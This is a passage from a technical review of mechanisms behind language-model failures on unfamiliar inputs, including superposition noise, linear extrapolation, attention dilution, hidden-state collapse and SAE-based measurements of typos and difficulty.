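For m = 65,536 and k = 50, this comes to about 8,600 dimensions. Doubling the number of stored features raises it only to about 8,800, while doubling the number of active ones raises it to about 19,000. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large k and m, so these figures are rough.

The theory therefore predicts errors on inputs that activate unusually many features, or features that seldom occurred together in training. Unfamiliar inputs may not do either. A misspelt word might activate many weak, irrelevant features, or it might just fail to activate the usual ones. To find out which, researchers would have to count the active features on corrupted text.

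Trained networks may also remove much of the noise. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tests whether language models respond differently to changes along feature directions than to changes along other directions, as they must if they filter out interference. It models the response with an exponent p, which measures this selectivity. With p = 2, the response can't favour more directions than the space has dimensions, so error correction under superposition requires p > 2. If models do correct such errors, √(k/d) overstates the noise that reaches the output.

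It is unclear whether small networks compute in superposition even on tasks designed to make them do so. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a dispute over one such task, in which a network with 50 units has to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Some researchers argue that networks trained with the usual squared error mostly rely on a mixing term and don't compute in superposition. Others found that training on the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight, produces a network that does. If so, how a network packs its features depends on the training objective, which makes the packing look less like an independent cause of failure.

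To refute the interference account of a particular failure, researchers would have to subtract the contributions of the other active features from the hidden state and find that the model still gets the answer wrong. This requires a correct list of the active features, which a sparse autoencoder may not supply for unfamiliar inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "refusal" feature found in chat-formatted data that failed to generalise when the same model read web text.

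### Straight lines beyond the data

A feed-forward network with ReLU units computes a piecewise-linear function, which consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Training places the creases where the function must bend to fit the data. Beyond the last crease, no data require another bend, so the last flat piece continues forever.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, illustrate this with networks trained on x² between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so beyond that point a ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 the line gives 27, but the right answer is 36. At x = 30 it gives 171, but the right answer is 900.

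Any piecewise-linear function with finitely many pieces must eventually become linear as its input moves in a fixed direction. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that trained networks do so almost immediately outside the training range, where straight lines fitted to their predictions explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved a version of this for two-layer networks trained on squared error, idealised as having infinite width and infinitely small training steps. As an input moves away from the origin in any fixed direction, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant, and the difference between the slope and that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/distance.

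Extrapolating in straight lines works if the true rule is also linear. Xu and colleagues proved that the network then learns the rule everywhere, provided that the training data cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input dimension constant during training, or restricted some dimensions to negative values, the networks extrapolated badly even on linear rules. They compare this to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing. The theorem concerns the geometry of the training examples, so it is as much a result about data coverage as about representations.

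Large language models mostly use smooth functions such as GELU instead of ReLU, but this doesn't help by itself. A GELU network that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000.

Other parts of a language model matter more, because normalisation steps keep hidden states from growing without limit and the final probabilities can't exceed 1. Rocha and colleagues therefore restrict their claim about diverging predictions to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. They cite experiments by Kang and colleagues in which the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs instead moved towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. That constant was the one that would have done best on the training data. A language model that behaved this way would fall back on common continuations.

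Distance is also hard to interpret for text. Every token in a base-9 sum is familiar and only the combination is rare, so the sum may not be "far" from the training data in the theorem's sense. A transformer as a whole also isn't piecewise linear, even if its feed-forward parts are, because attention multiplies hidden states by one another.

If the hidden states of failed inputs lay well inside the range that training covered, this mechanism could not explain the failures. Xu and colleagues showed that not all neural networks extrapolate in straight lines. Their two-layer network, whose units square their inputs, extrapolated quadratic functions well, although a four-layer version did not.

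### Attention that spreads out with length

Attention takes a weighted average of information from the tokens it can see. It gives each token a score, takes the exponential of every score and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. This operation is the softmax. Let δ be the gap between the highest and lowest scores among n tokens. One token gets the largest possible weight if it has the highest score and all the others have the lowest, so

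weight ≤ e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1).

For δ = 8, e^δ is about 2,981. The largest possible weight is then 0.75 among 1,000 tokens and 0.03 among 100,000.

A model could avoid this by widening the gap as the input gets longer, but only up to a point. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved this limit in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024). In a standard transformer, the vocabulary is finite and every layer is a continuous function, so the scores stay within fixed bounds however long the input is. Every weight must therefore shrink towards zero as the input grows. The proof doesn't apply to attention that looks only at a limited window of nearby tokens, or to designs that don't force the weights to add up to 1.

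The length at which this matters depends on the gap. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of code to two versions of Gemma, an open model from Google, and measured the gap in each attention head (one of the attention operations that run in parallel in a layer). The average gap in the 2B model was 5.69, which lets a head give a single token at most 7% of the weight among 4,000 tokens. The largest gap was 14.78, which would allow up to 72% even among a million tokens. The theorem also applies to a head with that gap, but it only matters in practice at lengths that hardly anyone uses.

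The same paper trains a small network with a single attention head to report a property of the largest item in a set. The sets used in training had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384, and the attention weights became more spread out as the sets grew.

Veličković and colleagues tried to counteract the spreading by sharpening the attention. They adjusted the softmax according to how spread out the weights were, without retraining, but accuracy rose only from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. They point out that on larger sets the wrong item may get the highest score, and sharper attention then gives that item even more weight. So most of the loss in this experiment may come from wrong scores on unfamiliar set sizes rather than from spreading.

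A more common remedy is to multiply the scores by the logarithm of the input length. A gap of g then becomes g · log n, and since e^(g · log n) = n^g, the leading token's advantage grows at least as fast as the number of competing tokens if g is at least 1. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that this rate is critical in a simplified model. With weaker scaling all the tokens collapse to a single direction, and with stronger scaling each token attends only to itself. Other analyses had found different rates. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that these differ because the right rate depends on how many competing tokens have scores close to the highest.

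Such scaling helps on some tasks. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) reports that one architecture finds a sentence hidden in a long text much better with length-dependent scaling. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) also argues that models fail to find the right document among a very large number because attention spreads out. It tests length-aware scaling as a remedy, along with shortlisting the documents first.

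Logarithmic scaling does very little on other tasks. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), it raised a model's score at 16,000 tokens from 92% to 98% on retrieving one of several marked items, but only from 17% to 19% on tracking the values of variables through the text. Spreading attention may well account for most of the retrieval errors, but something else probably causes the variable-tracking errors, since scaling removed so few of them. If the relevant token still had a large attention weight when the model erred, that would rule out spreading more directly.

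Information that receives a small attention weight is not always lost, because a later step can amplify it. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) found that normalising the output of attention may reduce the damage on several algorithmic tasks.

### Collapse of the final hidden state

Averaging over many tokens can also make different inputs look the same. Suppose an attention head averages the digits of a string with equal weights. The average is 1 for a string of n ones, and 1 − 1/n if one of the digits is a zero. Many language models compute in bfloat16, a number format with no values between 1 − 1/256 and 1. For strings of 512 or more digits, 1 − 1/n rounds to 1, so the head's output is the same with or without the zero.

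*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for whole transformers. It compares a sequence with a copy whose last token is repeated once more. If information about position fades with distance, the final hidden states of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. At some length, the difference becomes too small for the number format to represent, so the model must give the same answer for both. If the repeated token is a one and the question is "How many ones are there?", that answer is wrong for at least one of the sequences.

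The effect appears in inputs of ordinary length. In Gemma 7B, the final hidden states of two such rows of ones differed by little more than rounding error at about 50 digits. Varied digits delayed the collapse, and a comma after every third digit kept the hidden states well apart. Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5, a larger Google model from 2024, for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero. It began to wrongly answer "one" at about 300 digits. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that a model writes each new token from the latest hidden state, so the defect can recur at every step.

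Two inputs with identical final hidden states get identical predictions whatever the unembedding matrix is, so here the geometry makes an error unavoidable when the two inputs need different predictions. But the architecture, the number format and the length of the input produce this geometry, so it mediates their effect and isn't an independent cause. The theorem also holds whether or not the model trained on long rows of ones, so the limit it describes applies to long, repetitive inputs even when they are familiar.

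Collapse probably doesn't explain all of Gemini's errors on this task. A hint that the last digit is "not necessarily a 1" improved its answers considerably. The hint doesn't reveal the digit, so the zero must still have been available somewhere in the hidden states, but the model failed to use it without the hint. Collapse can't explain any error where the two final hidden states remain clearly different.

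### Separate directions for separate parts

A new combination of known parts, such as a purple giraffe, should be easy to handle if the model represents the parts separately. Suppose that an input has two parts, an object a and a colour b. Its representation is factored if the hidden state has the form

h(a, b) = m + u(a) + v(b),

where m is a fixed vector, u(a) depends only on the object and v(b) only on the colour. Suppose also that every u vector is at right angles to every v vector. If a readout w lies in the space of the u vectors, then w · v(b) = 0 and

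w · h(a, b) = w · m + w · u(a).

The reading for the object is then the same for every colour, including colours that never appeared with that object in training.

Ten objects and ten colours make 100 combinations. If the representation is additive, 19 examples are enough to determine all 100 hidden states: one starting combination, nine that change only the object and nine that change only the colour. If the representation is entangled, the formula has an extra term r(a, b) that depends on the pair. Training then determines r(a, b) only for the pairs in the training data, and a readout may fail on any other pair.

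A readout can ignore the direction v completely even if u and v aren't at right angles, as long as the readout itself is at right angles to v. But if the angle between u and v is θ, such a readout picks up only sin θ of u, so any other noise becomes 1/sin θ times as large relative to the signal. This factor is a harmless 1.15 at 60 degrees, but 5.8 at 10 degrees. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) makes the same argument in general form. In theory, a decoder can recover sparse features exactly even when their directions are very similar, but only if there is no noise, and the paper assumes that real models have some.

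They turn this into a score that predicts which combinations a model will get wrong. For a set S of feature directions that matter in a given case, the score is

max over i in S of (1/|S|) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over the other directions j in S,

where cos(aᵢ, aⱼ) is the cosine of the angle between two directions. With two directions it is half the absolute cosine, so it is 0 at right angles, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0.49 at 10 degrees. The directions come from inputs that contain each part separately, which means that nobody has to run the model on the combination itself.

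Lu and colleagues first tested the score on small transformers that learned SCAN, an artificial language of commands built from words such as "jump", "left" and "twice". Every model saw 100,000 training examples, but these covered from 4% to 80% of the distinct commands, depending on the model. Except in models that got almost every command right or almost every command wrong, commands with higher interference scores had lower accuracy. Command length and how often the words occurred together did not explain this.

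Coverage also changed the geometry. With few distinct commands in the data, the vectors for action words clustered together, as did those for modifiers such as "twice", but they spread out more evenly as the number of commands grew. This fits the idea that geometry mediates the effect of data coverage, but doesn't prove it.

The tests on language models used two-hop questions, such as "When was the author of *1984* born?", and included only those whose halves the model could answer separately. When the researchers grouped the questions for Llama 3.2 3B by interference score, groups with higher scores tended to have lower accuracy (correlation −0.855). Models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters showed similar patterns. The score also helped predict which facts a model would fail to recall in another language, though not for Chinese in Qwen2.5, a model that may store facts in Chinese directly.

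A correlation across groups is usually much stronger than one across individual questions, so −0.855 overstates how well the score predicts a single answer. Lu and colleagues also didn't move directions apart in a language model to see whether its answers improved. Close directions may cause the errors, or something else, such as too few training texts that use both relations, may cause both. If someone separated the directions without adding information and the errors remained, the geometric explanation would fail for those questions.

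### Exactness as a single criterion

Rocha and colleagues try to give a single account of failures to extrapolate and failures to apply a rule to new individuals. According to their criterion, a system generalises to an input outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses there is "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data. Two things are structurally equivalent if their parts and operations correspond on every admissible input. A program that multiplies x by itself is structurally equivalent to squaring, apart from rounding, but a network fitted to samples of x² isn't, however small its error on those samples.

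They first observe that a piecewise-linear network can represent only piecewise-linear functions exactly. It can extrapolate |x| perfectly, because |x| consists of two straight lines, but it fails to extrapolate x². They then consider models that store a separate fitted vector for each individual, as some systems for family trees and other networks of facts do. Such a model may learn that Alice is Charlie's grandparent by arranging these people's vectors suitably. It has no vector for someone who wasn't in the training data, so it can't apply the rule "a parent's parent is a grandparent" to that person. In both cases, the model has fitted an approximation to its training examples instead of learning the rule.

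They propose that an output inherits the limits of every fitted component used to compute it, and they use this rule to decide which systems have this problem. A transformer's output passes through fitted feed-forward networks in every layer, so it inherits their limits. Errors can also accumulate over several steps. If each step adds an error of 0.0001 and doubles the error it receives, the total can reach about 105 after 20 steps, whereas it stays below 0.0002 if each step halves the error it receives.

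One of their experiments shows how much the right kind of rule can matter. They trained models on 1,200 points of the function sin(x² + y²) within a narrow ring and tested them further out. A group of neural networks did badly everywhere outside the ring. A search over formulas recovered the exact function when sine was among the available operations, but returned a wrong formula when it wasn't. Including sine was not enough for a neural network, since one built from sine units also extrapolated badly.

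Rocha and colleagues support the criterion with an argument and examples, and say it is not a theorem. Its plausibility depends on what "generalises" means. If it means agreeing with the true rule on every input an opponent might choose, then something like exactness is almost necessary by definition. But the criterion is false if "generalises" means doing as well on a new kind of input as on the old. The sentiment classifier trained on film reviews did slightly better on Yelp reviews, though it is clearly not structurally equivalent to the process by which people write reviews.

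The argument about new individuals also applies poorly to language models. Rocha and colleagues limit this part of the argument to models with one fitted vector per individual. A language model doesn't need such a vector, because it builds a hidden state for an unfamiliar name from the name's tokens and the surrounding text. GPT-4o, for instance, did almost as well on school mathematics problems after Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers. The argument may apply better to facts that a model has to recall from its weights, as the reversal curse suggests.

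Errors accumulate less when a model writes out its steps, because choosing a token discards small errors in the hidden state. A written "7" is exactly a "7", even if the model gave it a probability of only 0.98. Column addition in base 10 has 200 cases, one for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. A model that gets all 200 right and keeps its place can add numbers of any length without accumulating error, even though its components are fitted approximations. Such a model could be described as having learned a structure equivalent to addition, but if every success counts as evidence of a hidden exact structure, the criterion no longer predicts which systems will succeed.

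Rocha and colleagues rely on older studies for their claims about present language models. One is a 2024 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues, which they quote as showing that models "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning". But much of the drop in accuracy in that paper's best-known experiment probably came from ambiguous wording. The other evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, where networks that wrote a program did better at precise computation and networks that gave the answer directly did better at fuzzier perceptual tasks. This fits the criterion, because running a program is exact. But a fitted network wrote those programs, for puzzles it hadn't seen. The criterion allows this as a form of search, so it doesn't limit what a language model can achieve by writing and running code.

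Rocha and colleagues name results that would refute their criterion. One is steady improvement, with more data or parameters, on a rule that the network can't represent exactly. Newer models' success at arithmetic in unusual bases, such as base 9, somewhat resembles this. But these models may have trained on many more such sums, in which case base 9 is no longer outside their training distribution and their success doesn't test the criterion.

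## Measurements of hidden states as inputs become less familiar

In two papers from 2026, researchers gave open models steadily harder or stranger inputs and measured how the models' hidden states changed. Jin and colleagues found that the final hidden state becomes sparser as tasks get harder, while Suresh and colleagues found that typos cause a model to activate more features. Both results can be true, despite seeming to conflict, because the two teams measured different properties of different vectors.

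### Harder tasks and sparser final states

Jin and colleagues examined the last layer's hidden state for the last token of the prompt, the vector the model uses to choose the first token of its answer. Their main measure is Top-k energy, which is higher for sparser vectors. They also report the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. For a vector of fixed Euclidean length, a lower ℓ1 norm means a sparser vector, but the norm also falls if the whole vector shrinks.

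The experiments varied difficulty in four ways. The first used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, Top-10% energy rose with the level. The second added five or ten plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that already had ten options, for example by flipping the sign of an existing wrong answer. The final states became sparser in nearly all of the 14 subjects.

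In the third experiment, each question followed a short passage that either agreed or conflicted with what the model had learned. In one pair of passages, the only difference is that one says an equation shows the equality of "two" expressions and the other says "9". In Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, conflicting passages raised Top-5% energy by 1.1 percentage points, and models with up to about 70 billion parameters showed the same trend. The fourth experiment embedded questions in 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of background text. Longer backgrounds made the hidden states sparser, but only in the last few layers.

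The strength of the relationship depends on what the correlation is computed over. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy has a correlation of −0.915 with Top-10% energy. This correlation is apparently over averages for the five difficulty levels, since the answer to a single problem is either right or wrong. With five points, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about 3% of the time. Almost any two quantities that change steadily from level to level will also correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated.

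The correlations are much weaker across individual problems. DeepMath-103K contains about 103,000 mathematics problems with difficulty scores. These scores correlate with Top-5% energy at 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty accounts for about 2% and 7% of the variation in that energy. At layer 8 of the smaller model, the correlation is slightly negative (−0.07). Sparsity may therefore help to compare the average difficulty of two large sets of problems, but it predicts the difficulty of any one problem poorly.

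Some of the difference in sparsity may come from the answer the model is about to give. The paper's appendix lists a prompt for the conflict experiment that asks the model to judge a statement and reply "True" or "False", so agreeing statements call for "True" and conflicting ones for "False". The final state has to differ between the two because it determines the next token, and the state for "False" may happen to be sparser. We could check this by asking the model to reply with the opposite labels.

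One version of the paper calls the pattern "a coherent causal chain", and another calls it "a coherent relationship". The weaker wording fits the evidence better because none of the four experiments changes sparsity directly.

Jin and colleagues use sparsity to choose worked examples for a prompt, picking ones whose difficulty suits the question. Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of MATH-500 with this method and 75.2% with an established one. The difference is seven problems out of 500 and could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

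### A model trained on an artificial network of facts

To control which inputs are unfamiliar, Jin and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on an artificial network of facts. Each fact is a short string such as "Q17 P3 Q52", which means that entity 17 has relation 3 to entity 52. Some facts follow from others by rules of the form

r₃(x, z) ⇐ r₁(x, y) and r₂(y, z).

For instance, if r₁ and r₂ both mean "is a parent of", r₃ means "is a grandparent of". The model receives the first entity and the relation and must output the second entity.

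One of the three test sets contains facts from the training data. The other two contain facts that the model never saw but could deduce, one set by rules with at least three steps and the other by rules with one or two. The paper labels the long-rule set in-distribution in its main table but counts it as out-of-distribution in the appendix. The table below gives accuracy and Top-5% energy, both in per cent, for some of the models.

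| Model | Training steps | Accuracy: seen / long rule / short rule | Top-5% energy: seen / long rule / short rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 billion parameters | 2,500 | 64 / 42 / 31 | 26.11 / 26.03 / 26.26 |
| 0.17 billion | 2,500 | 81 / 58 / 37 | 27.64 / 27.58 / 27.76 |
| 1.34 billion | 1,500 | 78 / 57 / 37 | 30.28 / 30.54 / 30.84 |
| 1.34 billion | 2,500 | 81 / 63 / 38 | 29.60 / 29.75 / 30.11 |

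In the largest model, the final states become only slightly sparser as accuracy falls. Top-5% energy rises by half a percentage point while accuracy drops from 81% to 38%. Even on the hardest facts, Top-5% energy is only about two points higher than that of a vector of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, which is about 27.9%.

In the smaller models, accuracy can fall without an increase in sparsity. In the model with 0.17 billion parameters, accuracy is 23 points lower on unseen long-rule facts than on seen facts, while Top-5% energy is very slightly lower. Jin and colleagues suggest that the pattern emerges only in models that are large enough and trained enough. This is possible, but only one of their models shows the full pattern, and the table has no error bars.

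Short-rule facts are harder than long-rule facts because they are ambiguous. According to the appendix, several entities often satisfy a short rule, while a long rule usually leaves only one. The short-rule facts needn't be any less familiar, so the comparison between seen facts and unseen long-rule facts best isolates familiarity. In that comparison, Top-5% energy rises by 0.15 points in the largest model after 2,500 steps. The remaining 0.36 points of the increase come from moving to the ambiguous short-rule questions.

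Jin and colleagues also tracked the hidden states during training. Early on, the states become sparser, which they interpret as the network discarding noise and selecting useful features. Later the states become denser again while accuracy improves or levels off, which they interpret as the network spreading information over more coordinates. They conclude that a model has dense states for patterns it has mastered, and that unfamiliar inputs leave it in a sparse default state.

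If that were right, the states for facts in the training data should become denser faster than the states for other facts. But between 1,500 and 2,500 steps, the largest model's states became denser by about the same amount for all three kinds of fact, with Top-5% energy falling by 0.68 points for seen facts, 0.79 for long-rule facts and 0.73 for short-rule facts. By the end, the short-rule facts had denser states (Top-5% energy of 30.11) than the seen facts had at 1,500 steps (30.28), even though the model got only 38% of the short-rule facts right, compared with 78% of the seen facts at the earlier point. The model with 0.17 billion parameters also went through both phases without developing the graded pattern, so the phases alone can't explain it.

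The paper gives a mathematical derivation of the two phases, but it doesn't support this reading either. The derivation tracks the average absolute value of the coordinates,

S(h) = (1/d) · Σ |hⱼ|,

where d is the number of coordinates in the hidden state h. Unlike Top-k energy, S also falls when the vectors merely shrink. In the first phase, S falls because of weight decay, a penalty that pulls the network's weights towards zero. Yet the appendix states that the experiment used no weight decay.

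In the second phase of the derivation, S rises because errors on persistently hard training examples keep pushing those examples' active coordinates to larger values. The growth therefore comes from examples the model has failed to master, which is close to the opposite of "familiar means dense". The theorem proves that S rises whenever its conditions hold, but not that the second phase must follow the first.

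### Typos and extra features

Suresh and colleagues made inputs unfamiliar in a more controlled way, by adding typos. Their small GPT-2 model reads text one character at a time and was trained on stories that should contain no typos. In each chosen word, they swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one nearby on the keyboard, or changed the capitalisation. None of these typos changes a word's length, so the corrupted story has exactly as many tokens as the original.

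They then passed the hidden states from layer 6 of 8 through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same clean stories, and counted the different features active anywhere in a story. The count rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words. When every word had a typo, it was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

This count covers a whole story, but the earlier interference estimate requires the number of features active in a single hidden state. Suppose that each character of the text activates 50 features. If the clean version activates 400 different features in total and the misspelt version activates 520, the count rises by 30%, even though each hidden state still has 50 active features.

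Suresh and colleagues combine two signs of unfamiliarity into what they call an energy score. (It has nothing to do with Top-k energy.) For a hidden state x, the SAE finds feature strengths z and uses its dictionary D to rebuild the state as Dz. The score is

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where s is the median rebuilding error on the SAE's training data and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which feature i is active. The first term is large if the SAE rebuilds the state badly. The second is large if the state activates rare features. A feature that is active on 1% of the training examples gets a weight of about 4.6, one that is active on 0.1% gets 6.9, and one that is active on exactly half gets 0.

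The average score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 when half the words had typos. As the formula is written, the first term is around 1 for a typical training state, so nearly all of a score above 500 must come from the second. The second term multiplies each feature's weight by the feature's strength, so a hidden state can score higher by activating the same rare features more strongly, without activating more of them.

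The score detects typos well. Its AUC for distinguishing clean stories from stories with typos was 0.999 when 80% of the words had typos and 0.815 when 20% did. The entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, reached only 0.784 and 0.573. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a hidden state is from the average relative to the data's spread, came much closer, at 0.982 and 0.762.

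The energy score also responds to unfamiliar style. Shakespeare's works averaged 600.4 and a collection of more modern poetry averaged 558.0. By this measure, correctly spelt Shakespeare is less familiar to the model than a children's story with a typo in every second word.

Suresh and colleagues tested whether typos also reduce accuracy by adding them to the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They left numbers alone because changing a digit would change the question. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model. With typos in 75% of the words, GPT-4o mini scored 68.8%, only about 6 points lower than with typos in 5%.

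A loss of nearly 16 points is surprisingly large when a 40-word question would contain only two typos. Memorisation may be part of the explanation, because MMLU is old and widely copied, and a model that has seen a question word for word may lose that advantage when the wording changes. Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version designed to avoid questions from the training data. Llama fell only from 53.7% to 46.3%, even with typos in 75% of words. The lower starting score on MMLU-CF doesn't explain the smaller drop. If we subtract the 25% that guessing would give with four options, Llama lost about 38% of its above-guessing score on MMLU and 26% on MMLU-CF.

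The number of active features in Llama rose by about 10% on MMLU-CF at the highest typo rate. Typos also lowered accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show that the extra features caused the errors. A misspelt word carries less usable information about the question's meaning, which could separately raise the feature count and lower accuracy. Suresh and colleagues call the extra features "spurious", but some may represent the typo itself or help the model guess the intended word.

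### How a state can be sparser and contain more features

The apparent contradiction disappears once we distinguish coordinates from features. Take a space with four coordinates and a dictionary of four features:

- f₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1)
- f₂ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1)
- f₃ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1)
- f₄ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

The vector f₁ uses one feature and has a Top-25% energy of 0.25. The sum f₁ + f₂ is (1, 1, 0, 0), which uses two features and has a Top-25% energy of 0.5. Adding all four features gives (2, 0, 0, 0), with a Top-25% energy of 1. In this dictionary, activating more features makes the vector sparser. If the features pointed along the coordinate axes instead, activating more of them would make it denser. Without knowing how a model's features are oriented, we can't infer the number of active features from the Top-25% energy, or the energy from the number of features.

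The two papers differ in several other ways.

| | Jin and colleagues | Suresh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes in the input | Difficulty, conflict with learned facts, length | Spelling and style |
| What they measure | How evenly the coordinates share the squared length | Active dictionary features and rebuilding error |
| Layer | The last | Mainly layer 6 of 8 in the small model and 19 of 32 in Llama |
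| Tokens | The last token of the prompt | Mostly the whole text |

The most important difference between the two papers may be in which layers the effect appears. Jin and colleagues found that sparsity was clearly related to difficulty only near the end of the network, where the model is preparing its next token. In the small GPT-2 model, the energy scores from the first layer to the last mostly agreed on which stories had typos. It isn't surprising that even the first layer reacts to a typo, since it is visible in the input, whereas a problem's difficulty can only emerge as the model processes it. The two papers probably observed different processes, so their results neither contradict nor confirm each other.

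Both teams studied Llama 3.1 8B, so a direct comparison would be simple. Researchers could compute both Top-k energy and the number of SAE features on the same typos and graded problems, for the same tokens at the same layers.

### Length, tokenisation and unfamiliar text for the SAE

Harder prompts are often longer. Adding background text or ten answer options lengthens a prompt, and more advanced mathematics problems probably take more words to state. If length itself makes the final state sparser, three of the four experiments by Jin and colleagues might show an effect of length rather than difficulty.

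Length can't be the whole explanation, because the prompts in the conflict experiment are almost identical in length and still differ in sparsity. In another test, Jin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B about the colour of the inside of a mango and put different text before the question. The Top-5% energy was 57% after a true sentence about bananas, 58% after a sentence about the capital of Canada, and 60% after a false sentence about bananas. It was 76% after the single word "Promotion", although this was the shortest prompt of the four.

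The jump is much larger than the differences between the other prompts. The stray word makes the prompt an odd piece of text without making the question much harder, which favours unfamiliarity over difficulty as the explanation. But very short prompts may have sparse final states whatever they contain. A result for the question without the stray word would help to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of length, but the paper doesn't report one.

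Tokenisation complicates the typo experiments on Llama. The small GPT-2 model uses single characters as tokens, so a typo never changes the number of tokens. Llama uses longer tokens, and a common word that is normally one token may split into three or four when it is misspelt. Each extra token produces another hidden state that can activate new features, so the number of different features counted over a whole question could rise even if every hidden state were as simple as before. Suresh and colleagues report no control for this in Llama, so some of its 10% increase may come from the longer token sequences. Counting features per token, or comparing with clean text that has the same number of tokens, would show how much.

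The SAE is also a trained network, and it may itself fail on unfamiliar inputs. If its dictionary has one feature pointing east and another pointing north, it needs only one feature for a state that points east, but two for a state that points north-east. The second state needs more features because the dictionary has no single feature for its direction, not because the state is more complicated. Similarly, a language model might represent "misspelt word" with one direction, and an SAE trained only on clean text would have to approximate it with several unsuitable features.

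Suresh and colleagues trained three more SAEs from different random starting points and got nearly identical results, which rules out an accident of one training run. The repeated runs don't address the problem here, because all of the SAEs were trained on the same clean stories. The Llama SAE was trained on chat logs, which probably contain many typos but look quite different from exam questions.

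A better test would be to leave the language model unchanged and train a new SAE on its hidden states for both clean and misspelt text. If misspelt text still needed more features than clean text, the increase would reflect something about the language model rather than a gap in the original SAE's dictionary. The energy score could detect unfamiliar text in either case, because detection only requires its hidden states to differ from those for clean text.

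### Training on the most unfamiliar examples

Suresh and colleagues then tested whether the energy score could help repair the failures. They sorted misspelt stories into ten equal groups by score and fine-tuned a separate copy of the small GPT-2 model on each group. The training ignored the model's predictions at the typos, so that the model would learn to read misspelt text without learning to make typos.

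Copies trained on stories scoring above the 70th percentile ended with a loss over 3% lower on new misspelt text than the copy trained on the lowest-scoring tenth. (The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.) The copy trained on the highest-scoring tenth reached the lowest-scoring copy's final loss in two-thirds of the training steps. When Suresh and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were minimal, which they think is because Llama had probably already seen many typos.

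When examples were sorted by energy score, the best group had a loss 3.2% lower than the lowest tenth. The difference was 1.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 0.3% for entropy, two other ways of choosing examples. But each method has a different lowest tenth, and a method could look good just because its lowest tenth was especially unhelpful, so these percentages don't show which method gives the lowest loss overall.

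The experiment directly changes the training data, not the geometry. High-scoring stories presumably contain more of what the model hasn't seen, so an explanation based purely on data coverage would also predict that the model learns more from them.

A further experiment comes closer to changing the geometry itself. Llama 3.1 8B had to answer questions about passages transcribed by speech-recognition software, which contain misheard and wrongly split words. Suresh and colleagues added small matrices to the model's attention layers and trained them to bring the SAE features at layer 19 for these noisy passages closer to the average for the clean originals.

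The training raised the share of exactly correct answers from 49.5% to 58.3% on noisy passages and from 60.0% to 67.9% on clean ones, so the gap shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.6. Most of the benefit had nothing to do with noise, and the training may have made Llama better at the task in general, perhaps by making its answers match the expected wording more often. If excess features were the main reason for the errors on noisy text, correcting those features should have closed much more of the gap.

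### Distance from answerable questions

*Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (Du, 2026) uses a third kind of measurement, the distance between a prompt's hidden states and those of a set of answerable prompts. Du averages the last-layer hidden states over all the tokens of a prompt, subtracts the average over all prompts, and takes the cosine distance to the centre of the answerable prompts. This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors.

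Du wrote pairs of questions in which a small change makes an answerable question unanswerable. For example, "What is the 6th Fibonacci number?" becomes "What is the last Fibonacci number?", and a question about the currency of Japan becomes one about the currency of Atlantis. A third group is about the output of short pieces of Python code, such as code that returns the largest element of a list, which doesn't exist if the list is empty. The table gives the results for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

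| Questions | Pairs | Average distance, answerable | Average distance, unanswerable | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 0.65–0.68 | 1.04–1.06 | 0.78–0.84 |
| Facts | 10 | 0.30–0.33 | 0.36–0.41 | 0.66–0.71 |
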